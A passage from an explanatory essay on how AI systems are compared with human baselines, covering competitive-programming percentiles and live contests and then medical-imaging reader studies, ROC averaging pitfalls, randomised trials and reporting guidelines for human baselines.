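Neither paper discusses the difference, but a likely reason is that they count different people. OpenAI used the leaderboard of active participants, while Quan and colleagues used the public ratings of all users. *LiveCodeBench Pro* also counts all contestants, and it agrees with CodeElo. It puts a model rated 804 in the top 70.7%, which is about the 29th percentile. (Its percentile column counts from the top, so a low number is good.)

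Including everyone adds many people who entered one or two contests and left. Quan and colleagues describe a Codeforces rating as starting at zero and moving halfway towards the person's current performance after each contest. Someone who performs at 800 would then be rated 400 after one contest, 600 after two and 700 after three. People who leave early therefore keep a rating far below their real level. About 13% of all users in CodeElo's table are rated between 348 and 437, a cluster consistent with this pattern.

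A leaderboard of active participants probably leaves out most of these people, because they no longer compete. If it left out only people rated below 808, removing 22% of all users would turn the 31st percentile into the 11th. But that would also turn o1-preview's 63rd percentile into the 52nd, and OpenAI gives the 62nd, so this can't be the whole explanation. The leaderboard probably also leaves out many higher-rated people who have stopped competing.

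The choice of population also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Between gpt-4o and o1, the percentile rises by 78 points in OpenAI's paper and by 61 in CodeElo's table, even though the models and their ratings are the same in both.

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) wrote up to a million programs per problem and submitted ten of them. *GrandCode* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives its rating as about 1300 and places it in the top 54% of competitors. In CodeElo's table, a rating of 1300 is in the top 34% of users. AlphaCode was therefore slightly worse than the median competitor by the first ranking and better than about two-thirds of users by the second.

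Both can be true because the 54% is AlphaCode's average place among the people who entered the contests it was tested on, and regular contestants make up a larger share of those people than of all the accounts on the site. CodeElo's table is also from late 2024, and the ratings may have shifted since 2022. "Top 54%" means just below the middle, though it is easy to misread as a result in the upper half.

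### Human contestants who use AI

Comparing an AI system with human standings assumes that the ranked contestants worked without AI. Codeforces restricts AI use in contests, but people compete from home without supervision, so the rule is hard to enforce.

In *AI has ruined this contest, especially for Div. 1 contestants*, SirOcylder (2025), a contestant, complained in October 2025 that a mathematical problem in Global Round 29 had suited language models too well. The post described a sudden wave of solutions from accounts that had otherwise struggled, which pushed honest contestants down the standings. An update says that the rating changes were rolled back. This is one person's account of one contest, but it shows how a single problem can distort a contest's standings.

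In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs of AI use in the practice records of 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. The signs were solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. They became more common among people who joined during the years when GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT appeared. Yao did not observe anyone using AI, and the timing of the change did not closely match either release. People who simply became better programmers might show similar signs. The study is also about practice, where using AI isn't against the rules, so it doesn't show how many people use AI in contests.

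If many contestants use AI, a model that finishes above 90% of them has done better than one that finishes above 90% of the same people working alone. But the percentage no longer compares the model with people working without help, as most readers assume it does. Ratings can't reveal the problem, because they would all stay the same if AI helped everyone equally.

Contestants' use of AI probably had little effect on the standings in OpenAI's twelve contests, which ended in August 2024, because gpt-4o, with its rating of 808, could not have helped a strong contestant much. Models from 2025 could help such a contestant, so a developer has to choose between old contests, whose solutions may be in the model's training data, and new ones, whose standings may include people using AI. A supervised contest with new problems avoids both difficulties, which is one reason the results from in-person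 finals are valuable.

### GrandCode's three first places

In March 2026, a group called DeepReinforce entered its system GrandCode in three live Codeforces rounds, and GrandCode came first in all of them. Li and colleagues describe it as the first AI system to consistently beat all human participants in live programming contests, and conclude that AI now surpasses the strongest human programmers.

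| Round | Division | Separate score | Joint score | Time to finish, joint entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1087 | 2 | 9,269 | 8,334 | 51 minutes |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | 16,511 | 15,008 | 101 minutes |
| 1089 | 2 | 11,596 | 9,506 | 57 minutes |

A live round is better evidence than a simulated one, because the problems are new and nobody can adjust the rules afterwards. But two of GrandCode's three rounds were in Division 2, where official contestants have ratings of at most 2100. Coming first there shows that GrandCode beats good programmers, which much weaker systems had already done. Only Round 1088 was open to the strongest contestants, so the claim that GrandCode "consistently" beats them is based on a single contest.

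To calculate the separate score, the team submitted each solution independently as soon as it was ready and added up the points. No single contestant earned that total, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out penalties for failed attempts. They consider the effect small because every problem took at most four attempts.

The joint score comes from one account that submitted solutions to all the problems, as a human contestant would. Codeforces removes accounts that it suspects of using AI, so the team held back this account's full set of submissions until the human contestants had nearly finished. The joint score is lower because the delay lost points. But the delay may also have helped, because by then the team could tell from the separate submissions which solutions passed.

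The joint score is the better one to compare with people because a contestant appeared in the standings with it. It was still enough for first place in every round. An entry that submitted each solution once, from one account, as soon as it was ready would have removed the need to choose between the two scores, and its score would probably have fallen between them. GrandCode's win in Round 1088 is therefore good evidence that it can beat a very strong field, but one contest doesn't show how often it would do so.

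### Live contests against the best

In December 2025, the company Sakana AI entered its system ALE-Agent, with special permission, in a heuristic contest on the Japanese site AtCoder. In these contests, nobody can find the perfect answer, so contestants compete to find the best approximate one. They had to plan the purchase of machines that produce apples and of machines that build those machines. ALE-Agent finished first, ahead of 804 people, after a close race with the runner-up.

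The win came in one four-hour contest, though, and ALE-Agent had entered several others without winning. Sakana AI calculates that ALE-Agent's results across all of them correspond to a rating of 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. Sakana AI reports both the win and the rating, and readers need both because the rating is the better guide to how ALE-Agent would do in the next contest, while the win shows how well it can do on a good day.

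The AtCoder World Tour Finals have a much smaller and stronger field. In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model competed for ten hours under the same conditions as the 12 human finalists. It led for much of the contest but finished second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm final, in which contestants must solve mathematical problems exactly.

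A year later, OpenAI won both finals. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people, but the OpenAI system won easily. Its margin is hard to judge because heuristic scores are hard to interpret. Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the system.

In the algorithm final, OpenAI's system scored almost twice as many points as the best of the 12 human finalists. The Decoder reports that the system had no internet access. After two hours it had failed several times on the two hardest problems, and it solved one of them only after about three hours. In earlier contests, it had typically solved every problem within an hour. The human finalists had a reason to try hard, since the organisers offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI.

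The twelve finalists had reached the final by beating nearly everyone else, so a system that clearly beats all of them should also beat almost every other contest programmer. Twelve randomly chosen people would be far too few to support a claim about what percentage of humans a system beats. The finalists' record is a strong reason to prefer a small elite field to a simulated percentile when the claim is about the best people.

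The 2026 olympiad adds a different kind of evidence because the developers ran their system several times. NVIDIA's Ultra-CC scored 535.4, against the top student's 498.27. Ginsburg reports that it worked on the problems before they were public, in the same two five-hour sessions, without internet access and with at most 50 submissions per problem. Ultra-CC was not an official contestant, and the olympiad did not supervise the run.

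The developers had adapted their method specifically for that one attempt. After the olympiad, they ran a more general version five times on the same problems. It scored 521.72 on average, with a range from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run fell below the top student's 498.27. If scores are normally distributed with about the spread this range suggests, roughly six runs in seven would beat the top student.

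The repeated runs make the result more convincing, even though one of them scored below the top student. They show that 535.4 was not an extraordinarily lucky score, and that the general version usually beats the top student's score. The student's attempt can't be repeated, and the student might have scored 20 points more or less on another day. The top score is also the best of nearly 400 students' scores, so it probably includes some good luck, which makes it harder for a typical run to beat.

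OpenAI's systems had scored at about the 49th percentile of this olympiad in 2024 and the 98th in 2025, when only five of 330 students scored higher. The 2026 result and both AtCoder finals leave little doubt that the best AI systems now beat the best human contestants under the same time limits.

### What the extra computing power leaves open

Under the same time limit, an AI system can use far more computing power than a human contestant. Ginsburg reports that Ultra-CC used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors at once. If all of them had run for the full ten hours, they would have used 7,600 processor-hours, while each student had one computer. The live system wrote up to 1,800 programs per problem over five rounds. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs, submitted ten and used the judge's response to improve the next set. In the last round, it wrote 1,000 and again submitted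 ten.

On the 2025 olympiad's problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC averaged 304 with a single attempt and scored 502 with five rounds of writing and correcting. The gold medal threshold that year was 438.3, so the model needed the complete system to compete with the best students. Ginsburg accordingly describes the 2026 result as a comparison of systems under the same time limits, but not with equal resources.

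A student who could try 1,800 ideas would score higher, so the contest doesn't show that Ultra-CC finds better ideas than the student. But choosing a correct program from 1,800 takes skill, as o1-ioi's difficulty with it in 2024 showed, and Ultra-CC had to do it under the same limit of 50 submissions.

In practice, the extra programs matter mainly because of their cost. Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on ALE-Agent's four-hour win, most of it on 4,773 calls to models from OpenAI and Google. That is $325 an hour, which is more than most programmers earn but not an unreasonable price for first place. OpenAI's AtCoder system also used extra computing power during the contest, but The Decoder's report doesn't say how much, so the result doesn't show how the system would compare with the finalists on a fixed budget. A contest organiser could test this by giving every entrant, human or machine, the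 same budget.

Beating most contest programmers, which is the weaker claim, takes an AI system far less computing power. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, o4-mini placed in the top 1.5% of contestants with only one attempt per problem, each costing about ten cents.

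## Do AI systems read medical images better than most doctors?

To compare an AI system with doctors, researchers first have to find out which patients had the disease. They can't check a reading of a medical image automatically, the way a programming contest checks a program by running it. Then they have to decide how to weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. Both steps affect how many doctors the system appears to beat.

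Researchers usually test this with a reader study, in which doctors and an AI system interpret the same set of medical images. *Artificial intelligence system reduces false-positive findings in the interpretation of breast ultrasound* describes a typical one, in which ten board-certified radiologists and an AI system rated ultrasound images of 1,024 breasts. The system had only the images, while the radiologists also had the patient's age and the technologist's notes on, for example, where the patient felt pain.

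The reference standard is the method used to determine the right answer for each image. In this study, laboratory tests confirmed cancer in 73 of the breasts, and biopsies of another 535 found nothing malignant. The researchers counted the remaining 416, which had no biopsy, as healthy because they still looked harmless one or two years later. This is reasonable but less certain than a biopsy.

About 7% of these breasts had cancer, far more than in routine screening, where doctors typically find five or six cancers per thousand women. Researchers add cancers because five are too few to reliably distinguish good readers from bad ones. Some add many more, as in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), where half the mammograms (breast X-rays) came from women with cancer, partly to find out how such a set affects the radiologists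 who read it.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. Any reader can raise one by lowering the other. For example, a radiologist who recalls every woman for more tests has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

Doctors differ a lot in how readily they call an image abnormal. OBG Management's *Do radiologists vary widely in how they interpret diagnostic mammograms?* (2008) reports on 123 radiologists whose sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100% and whose false-positive rate (100% minus specificity) ranged from 0 to 16%. They also differed in skill, since sensitivity varied substantially even among those with similar false-positive rates.

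An AI system usually gives each image a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as positive. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the system's sensitivity and false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. In the breast ultrasound study, the AI system had an AUC of 0.962 and the radiologists averaged 0.924.

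A doctor who only answers yes or no produces a single point instead of a curve. Researchers often count the doctor as beaten if that point lies below the system's curve. This is a fair test of skill, but it lets the system use a different cut-off against each doctor. A hospital has to choose one cut-off, and there the system might find more cancers than a particular doctor but also raise more false alarms.

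How researchers convert doctors' ratings into yes-or-no answers can change whether the doctors do better than an AI system. In *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system*, nine radiologists read breast ultrasound images, and the researchers converted their ratings in four ways. Radiologists with more than ten years of experience did better than the AI system under only two of them.

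### Why the average doctor looks worse than the doctors

Suppose a doctor forms a level of suspicion about each image. This level is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 among healthy patients and 2 among patients with cancer. Two doctors are equally good at telling the groups apart, but doctor A recalls every patient whose level is above 0, while doctor B recalls only those above 2.

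| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor A | 98% | 50% |
| Doctor B | 50% | 98% |
| Average of A and B | 74% | 74% |
| Either doctor with a cut-off of 1 | 84% | 84% |
| An AI system | 80% | 80% |

The AI system is less skilled than both doctor A and doctor B, even though it seems clearly better than the average doctor. If its developer moved the cut-off to match doctor A's specificity, the system would find 95% of cancers, compared with doctor A's 98%. At doctor B's specificity, it would find 38%, compared with doctor B's 50%.

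The average is misleading because the ROC curve bulges upwards. Both doctors' results lie on the curve, but their average is the midpoint of the straight line between them, which falls below it. The further apart their cut-offs are, the further below the curve the average falls. The AI system's result isn't lowered in this way because it isn't an average over different cut-offs.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, report that at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used averages of this kind or measures derived from them. They recommend fitting a curve through all the doctors' points instead. Researchers who combine studies of a diagnostic test have done this for decades, and standard software can do it from each doctor's counts of right and wrong answers. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer applied the method to several well-known studies:

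| Task | Doctors | AUC of the AI system | AUC of the doctors' curve (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer in photographs | 22 dermatologists | 0.94 | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) |
| Abnormal knee scans | Radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons | 0.937 | 0.953 (0.937 to 0.969) |
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 4 radiologists | 0.77 | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.83) |

In the skin cancer study, the dermatologists' average point lay inside the AI system's curve, so the system looked better than the average dermatologist. But only four of the 22 dermatologists were worse than that "average", and the dermatologists come out ahead in the new analysis. In the pneumonia study, the system still comes out ahead, but with only four radiologists, the difference could easily be luck. The original researchers called it significant, using a method that ignored how much radiologists differ from one another.

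These new figures are also rough. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer had to read most of the doctors' points off published graphs by eye, and the area under the doctors' curve depends on the curve's shape beyond the last of those points, at cut-offs that no doctor in the study used. The analysis therefore shows that the simple average was poor evidence that dermatologists were worse than the AI system in 2017, but it doesn't prove that they were better.

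The simple average is right for one purpose, which is predicting the results of a clinic that sends half its patients to doctor A and half to doctor B. That clinic will find 74% of cancers and clear 74% of healthy people. Replacing both doctors with the AI system would improve both figures, but asking the doctors to agree on a cut-off would improve them more and cost much less.

### Pathologists with a minute for each slide

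CAMELYON16 was a competition to build programs that detect breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The programs read digital images of 129 microscope slides, 49 of which contained cancer. Eleven Dutch pathologists examined the same slides under a microscope, with about two hours for the whole set, or less than a minute per slide. Another pathologist had no time limit and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide. The results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017:

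| Reader | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Best of 32 programs | 0.994 (95% interval 0.983 to 0.999) |
| Average of the five best programs | 0.960 (range 0.923 to 0.994) |
| Pathologist without a time limit | 0.966 (95% interval 0.927 to 0.998) |
| 11 pathologists with a time limit, average | 0.810 (range 0.738 to 0.884) |

The best program did better than all 11 pathologists who had a time limit. It also scored higher than the pathologist who took 30 hours, but the confidence intervals for their scores overlap. On the harder task of marking each individual tumour, the program and this pathologist both found 72.4% of the tumours, and the program marked about one false tumour for every 80 healthy slides.

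The hurried pathologists rarely raised false alarms, but they identified only about 63% of the slides that contained cancer, while the pathologist without a time limit identified about 94%. Small groups of tumour cells are easy to overlook, so a program that examines every part of the slide equally closely has an advantage over people who have to skim.

The organisers intended the two-hour session to resemble routine work, but pathologists can normally spend longer on a difficult case and order a stain that makes tumour cells stand out. The organisers used this stain to establish the right answers, but the pathologists in the study did not have it.

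The comparison without a time limit has the opposite weakness, because it involves only one pathologist. Another might have scored 0.93 or 0.99. The best program was the best of 32 on these slides, so its score probably includes some luck. The average of the top five programs is more reliable, and it is almost the same as that pathologist's score.

In an interview published as *Deep Learning Algorithms Can Detect Spread of Breast Cancer To Lymph Nodes*, one of the researchers describes both comparisons accurately. But when asked what patients and clinicians should take away, the researcher says algorithms can detect the spread of cancer "as well as or better than pathologists". This omits the time limit on the pathologists, which accounts for most of the algorithms' advantage.

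### The 157 dermatologists

*Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists* (Brinker et al., 2019) describes one of the largest reader studies by number of participants. Doctors from 12 German university hospitals looked at 100 dermoscopic images, close-up photographs taken through a lighted magnifier. Twenty showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and 80 showed harmless moles. The AI system was a neural network trained on 12,378 publicly available images.

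| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All dermatologists, average | 74.1% | 60.0% |
| Network, at the same sensitivity | 74.1% | 86.5% |
| Network, at the same specificity | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Chief physicians, average | 73.3% | 69.2% |
| Network, at the chief physicians' specificity | 84.5% | 69.2% |

The average dermatologist found about 15 of the 20 melanomas and wrongly flagged 32 of the 80 moles. With its cut-off set to find the same number of melanomas, the network wrongly flagged about 11 moles. Some of that gap comes from averaging, because the dermatologists used very different cut-offs, with sensitivities from 40% to 100% and specificities from 21.3% to 91.3%. The network also beat 136 of the dermatologists individually, which averaging cannot explain.

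The 157 ranged from junior doctors to heads of department. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), a large review that included this study, counted board-certified specialists and doctors of similar rank as experts. No study it covered had more than 91 experts or 94 non-experts, so between 66 and 94 of the 157 were not experts.

Later papers omit this detail. *Acral melanoma detection using dermoscopic images and convolutional neural networks* reports that the system outperformed 136 of 157 "experienced" dermatologists and describes them as board-certified. In the worst case for the network, only 63 of the 157 were specialists, and they included all 21 doctors it failed to beat. It would then have beaten 42 of the 63, or 67%. So it beat most of the specialists in the study, though the share may be lower than the 87% for all 157 dermatologists.

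The number of images is a bigger problem than the number of doctors. There were only 20 melanomas, so luck probably decided some of the individual comparisons. All 157 comparisons also used the same 20 melanomas. If these happened to suit the network, it would have had an advantage over every dermatologist, and testing more dermatologists would not have corrected it.

A companion study by the same group shows how much the type of image matters. Brinker, Hekler and colleagues tested a network on ordinary photographs of skin against 145 dermatologists from 12 German university hospitals in *A convolutional neural network trained with dermoscopic images*. The dermatologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 64.4%. At the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was only slightly higher, at 68.2%. This was still an achievement, because the network had trained only on dermoscopic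 images. But a headline based on this study would have said that AI equals dermatologists rather than that it beats nearly nine in ten of them.

A dermatologist in a clinic can ask whether a mole has grown or bled, feel it, and compare it with the patient's other moles, none of which is possible with a single photograph. *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer* describes a study that tested how much some of this extra information helps. When 58 dermatologists received clinical information and further pictures as well as the dermoscopic image, their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. Their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, which could have been chance. The AI system in the study still had a higher specificity than they did. Missing information therefore explains some of the gap between AI systems and dermatologists in such studies, but apparently not all of it.

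### Two ways to compare with radiologists

In January 2020, McKinney and colleagues at Google and several hospitals published a mammogram study in *Nature* that compared an AI system with radiologists in two ways.

In one reader study, six American radiologists read 500 mammograms, and the AI system outperformed all of them, with an AUC of 0.740 against their average of 0.625. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted any cancer that doctors confirmed within about two years, including some that may have been impossible to see at the time. Beating all six also shows only that the system would beat at least 54% of similar radiologists.

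The other comparison used decisions that radiologists had already made about real patients, in about 26,000 British women and 3,000 American ones. The researchers ran the AI system on the old mammograms and checked who had been right:

| | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduction in false positives | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Reduction in missed cancers | 9.4 points | 2.7 points |

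The British figures compare the system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram. In Britain, a second radiologist also reads it, and the two settle any disagreement, sometimes with the help of a third. The AI system was no worse than that joint decision by the study's criteria, but it was not better. The study therefore supported the claim that the system was better than a radiologist in Britain, but not that it was better than the service women there actually receive.

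Radiologists' past decisions have an important advantage as a human baseline, because they were made when a patient's health was at stake. The radiologists also had the patient's history and earlier mammograms, which the AI system did not use. But their decisions also partly determine the reference standard. When a radiologist recalls a woman and a biopsy finds cancer, the radiologist gets credit for it. When the AI system would have recalled a woman whom the radiologist sent home, there was no biopsy to check for cancer, so the study counts the system's decision as a false alarm unless she was later found to have cancer. This favours the radiologists, and following the women for several years only partly corrects it.

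The averaging problem affected this study too. When Oakden-Rayner and Palmer reanalysed the old decisions, the radiologists' average point fell below the 95% interval around their curve. Only a few radiologists did worse than that average, and they had read an even smaller share of the mammograms. The system's lead over a typical radiologist was probably smaller than the published margins suggest.

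### Radiologists do better at work

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, tested whether radiologists perform as well in an experiment as they do in the clinic. They had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms that they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them, and compared each radiologist's decisions in the experiment with the original clinical decisions.

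On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic than in the reader study (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another. A reader study can therefore underestimate how well and how consistently doctors perform in practice, which can make an AI system look better by comparison.

Nobody knows exactly why this happens. One reason may be that a mistake in an experiment harms no patient. A set of images with far more cancers than usual may also change how readily a radiologist recalls someone. The reference standard could explain part of the difference too, since cancers that a radiologist caught in the clinic are more likely to be known and therefore included in the set. Nine radiologists is also a small sample. But the result is a good reason to be cautious when an AI system beats doctors by a small margin in a reader study.

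An AI system doesn't get bored or careless in an experiment, but its results can also change when it moves into a clinic. Nagendran and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 350 children attended Chinese eye clinics. An AI system that diagnosed cataracts had been right 98% of the time in an earlier, non-randomised test. In the trial it was right 87% of the time, while senior consultants were right 99% of the time. Its error rate had risen from 2% to 13%. Its treatment recommendations also became less accurate, falling from 93% to 71%, against 97% for the consultants. (It was three times as fast, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it.)

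The radiologists did better in the clinic than in an experiment, while the cataract system did worse. If both effects are common, reader studies will tend to overstate how well AI systems perform relative to doctors.

### A review of 81 studies

To find out how common such weaknesses were, Nagendran and colleagues reviewed 81 non-randomised studies, published up to June 2019, that compared AI systems with doctors in medical imaging. The studies had a median of five doctors, four of them experts.

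In 45 of the studies, the doctors included non-experts, who can lower the average and make the AI system look better. Readers can easily correct for this when a study reports the experts' results separately, as 41 of the 45 did. In at least 33 studies, the doctors saw the image but no other clinical information.

Only nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the cases. Six of those nine took place in real clinical conditions. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 studies to be at high risk of bias, most often because of how the researchers analysed the data.

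The papers' abstracts showed little of this. Sixty-one of the 81 stated that AI performed at least as well as doctors. Twenty-three called it superior without mentioning that further prospective tests were needed. Seven studies suggested that doctors could already use the system, but only two of them had tested it prospectively in real conditions.

The systems in that review are now old, and prospective studies have since become more common, at least for skin cancer. HealthDay's *AI achieves comparable melanoma diagnostics to dermatologists* (2026) reports on a review of 11 such studies, with more than 2,500 patients and 50 dermatologists. The dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2%. The AI systems had a sensitivity of just over 80%, and the reviewers concluded that they and the dermatologists performed comparably.

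This result is much less dramatic than 136 out of 157. The dermatologists also did better than Brinker and colleagues' participants, who had a sensitivity of 74.1% and a specificity of 60%. The figures can't be compared directly because the patients and lesions were different, but the laboratory effect would produce such a difference. The sample of fifty dermatologists is also small. On current evidence, AI systems seem to diagnose melanoma about as well as dermatologists do in practice, which would still put them ahead of roughly half of dermatologists and nearly all other doctors.

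### General models and difficult scans

The systems described so far each do one job, but chatbots based on general models will discuss any scan a user uploads. In 2025, Datta and colleagues tested several of these chatbots in *Radiology's Last Exam*, where the reader has to name the diagnosis in 50 difficult cases, including X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.

Board-certified radiologists got 83% of the cases right, and radiologists in training got 45%. The best of the general models, OpenAI's GPT-5, got 30%. A few months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro got about half right, slightly more than the trainees but far less than the board-certified radiologists.

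Whether Gemini 3 Pro read scans "better than radiologists" therefore depended on whether trainees count as radiologists. Each case made up two percentage points of the score, so Gemini's six-point lead over the trainees amounted to only three cases. A few cases can't explain the lead of more than 30 points that fully trained radiologists had over Gemini.

The researchers chose unusual cases, while most scans in a hospital are normal or show something common. A model that fails on rare diseases might still do well on ordinary scans, or might make mistakes on them that this test would not reveal. The best score also rose by about 20 points within months, and both companies have released stronger models since, so these 2025 results are a poor guide to the general models available at the end of 2026.

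### Trials of doctors who use AI

The strongest evidence about AI in medical imaging comes from randomised trials, but most of them compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, rather than AI with doctors.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the system's marks to help them. The final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026:

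| | With AI | Standard reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, the radiologists found more cancers, raised no more false alarms, and did about 44% fewer readings. Cancers that appear between two screenings matter especially because they include those the radiologists missed and those that grow fast. The AI group had 12% fewer of these cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI did not meaningfully increase their number, and it succeeded.

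These are excellent results for AI in breast screening, but they don't show that the system reads mammograms better than most radiologists. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups, and the system's readings were never compared with theirs. A system that is worse than a typical radiologist could have produced the same improvement if it detected different things.

Suppose that a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers. One AI system finds only 60, but its successes have nothing to do with the radiologist's, so it finds 12 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. If the radiologist accepts every correct warning, they find 92 together. Another system finds 85, made up of the same 80 and five more, so it raises the total only to 85. The second system would beat this radiologist in a reader study and the first would lose badly, yet the first would save more patients. (This leaves out false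 alarms, which could make the first system much less attractive.)

The size of the benefit also depends on how doctors use the advice, which an AI system's rank among radiologists doesn't predict. A radiologist may dismiss a correct warning or trust a wrong one. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which nine radiologists read mammograms after an earlier reader gave an opinion. The researchers varied whether the radiologists knew if that reader was an AI system or a person, to see whether knowing changed their decisions.

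A study can show that AI helps radiologists without showing that it beats them. *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, a review, describes a study in which an AI system helped radiologists raise their AUC by 0.02 (p = 0.002). The system alone also scored 0.02 higher than the radiologists, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.33). Only the first result was significant, probably because it came from comparing radiologists with themselves, which removes much of the variation between people. Of the 30 studies in the review, 18 tested AI as an independent reader, so this research has mostly measured how AI ranks against radiologists.

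In some procedures, ranking an AI system against doctors makes no sense because the system can't examine a patient by itself. Nagendran and colleagues describe a trial with 1,058 patients in which a program analyzed the video during a colonoscopy and alerted the doctor to possible polyps. Doctors found adenomas, which can turn into cancer, in 29% of patients when they used the program and in 20% when they didn't.

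*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed women in routine screening at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the AI system, and 5.7 when neither did. The study did not assign women at random, so some of the difference could reflect which mammograms the radiologists chose to read with AI. The researchers adjusted for this as far as they could, and the result agrees with MASAI's.

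Trials of doctors using AI also have a human baseline, and it can change with practice. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a 2026 British study of 22 readers with an average of 13.5 years of experience with mammograms. Only one had used AI before. The others prepared with a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases, so the study measures how experienced readers perform with a tool that is new to them.

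## How should a result of this kind be reported?

The British breast-screening study is easy to judge because it gives the number of people who took part, their experience, and their training with the AI system. Many comparisons between people and AI systems leave out these details.

Wei and colleagues concluded that most of the 115 human baselines they reviewed were not very trustworthy. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026, with Wei as a co-author) lists the recurring problems, which include samples that are small or made up of whoever was easiest to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and no measure of uncertainty. Any of these can make a percentile unreliable. For example, if the people had harder questions than the model did, their lower scores are weak evidence that the model is better.

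Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, counted some of these omissions. They checked the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks for answering questions about images:

| What the paper reports | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| No human baseline | 52 |
| A human baseline, but not the number of people | 28 |
| A human baseline and the number of people | 21 |

Only one of the 101 papers stated a time limit for the human participants, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. Some of the others may have had no time limit, and Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell from the papers whether either is true.

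Kang and colleagues tested how much such details matter by having 153 people answer questions from ten of these benchmarks under different conditions. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and only six beat the second.

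No ordinary benchmark gives people only 80 milliseconds, so leaving out the time limit would usually hide a smaller gap than this one. But smaller differences in the procedure also affected scores. Even with unlimited time, people scored about five points higher when they read the question before seeing the image.

The most striking case is V*, a benchmark about small details in large images. Its published human score is 99%, but people in the experiment never did better than 61%, even with only two answers to choose from. They couldn't zoom in, so some of the details may have been too small to see. The two scores also come from different selections of questions, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, a model that scored 80% would look far worse than people against the published score and far better against the experiment's.

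Other reviews have found similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that about a third of them included a human baseline. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of that review, also titled *Measuring what matters*, reports that only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests in their comparisons. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) looked at studies in which people rate AI-written text. It found that 23% didn't report how many raters they used, and none calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

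### What existing guidelines cover

Wei and colleagues turned their criteria into a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They drew on how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people, so most of the advice isn't specific to one kind of task.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is narrower and more concrete. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and most have both a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. Three of them deal with human baselines:

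| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The people | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them |
| Their scores | An average or other summary | Its uncertainty, and any differences between their test and the model's |
| Their conditions | The time they had, and resources such as internet access | Their incentives, and how long they spent on a typical question |

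The developer's own report has to contain this information, even if someone else ran the baseline and published it elsewhere. A developer that has no human baseline must explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as a threshold that a panel of experts has agreed on. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed study can meet every criterion if the developer describes it fully.

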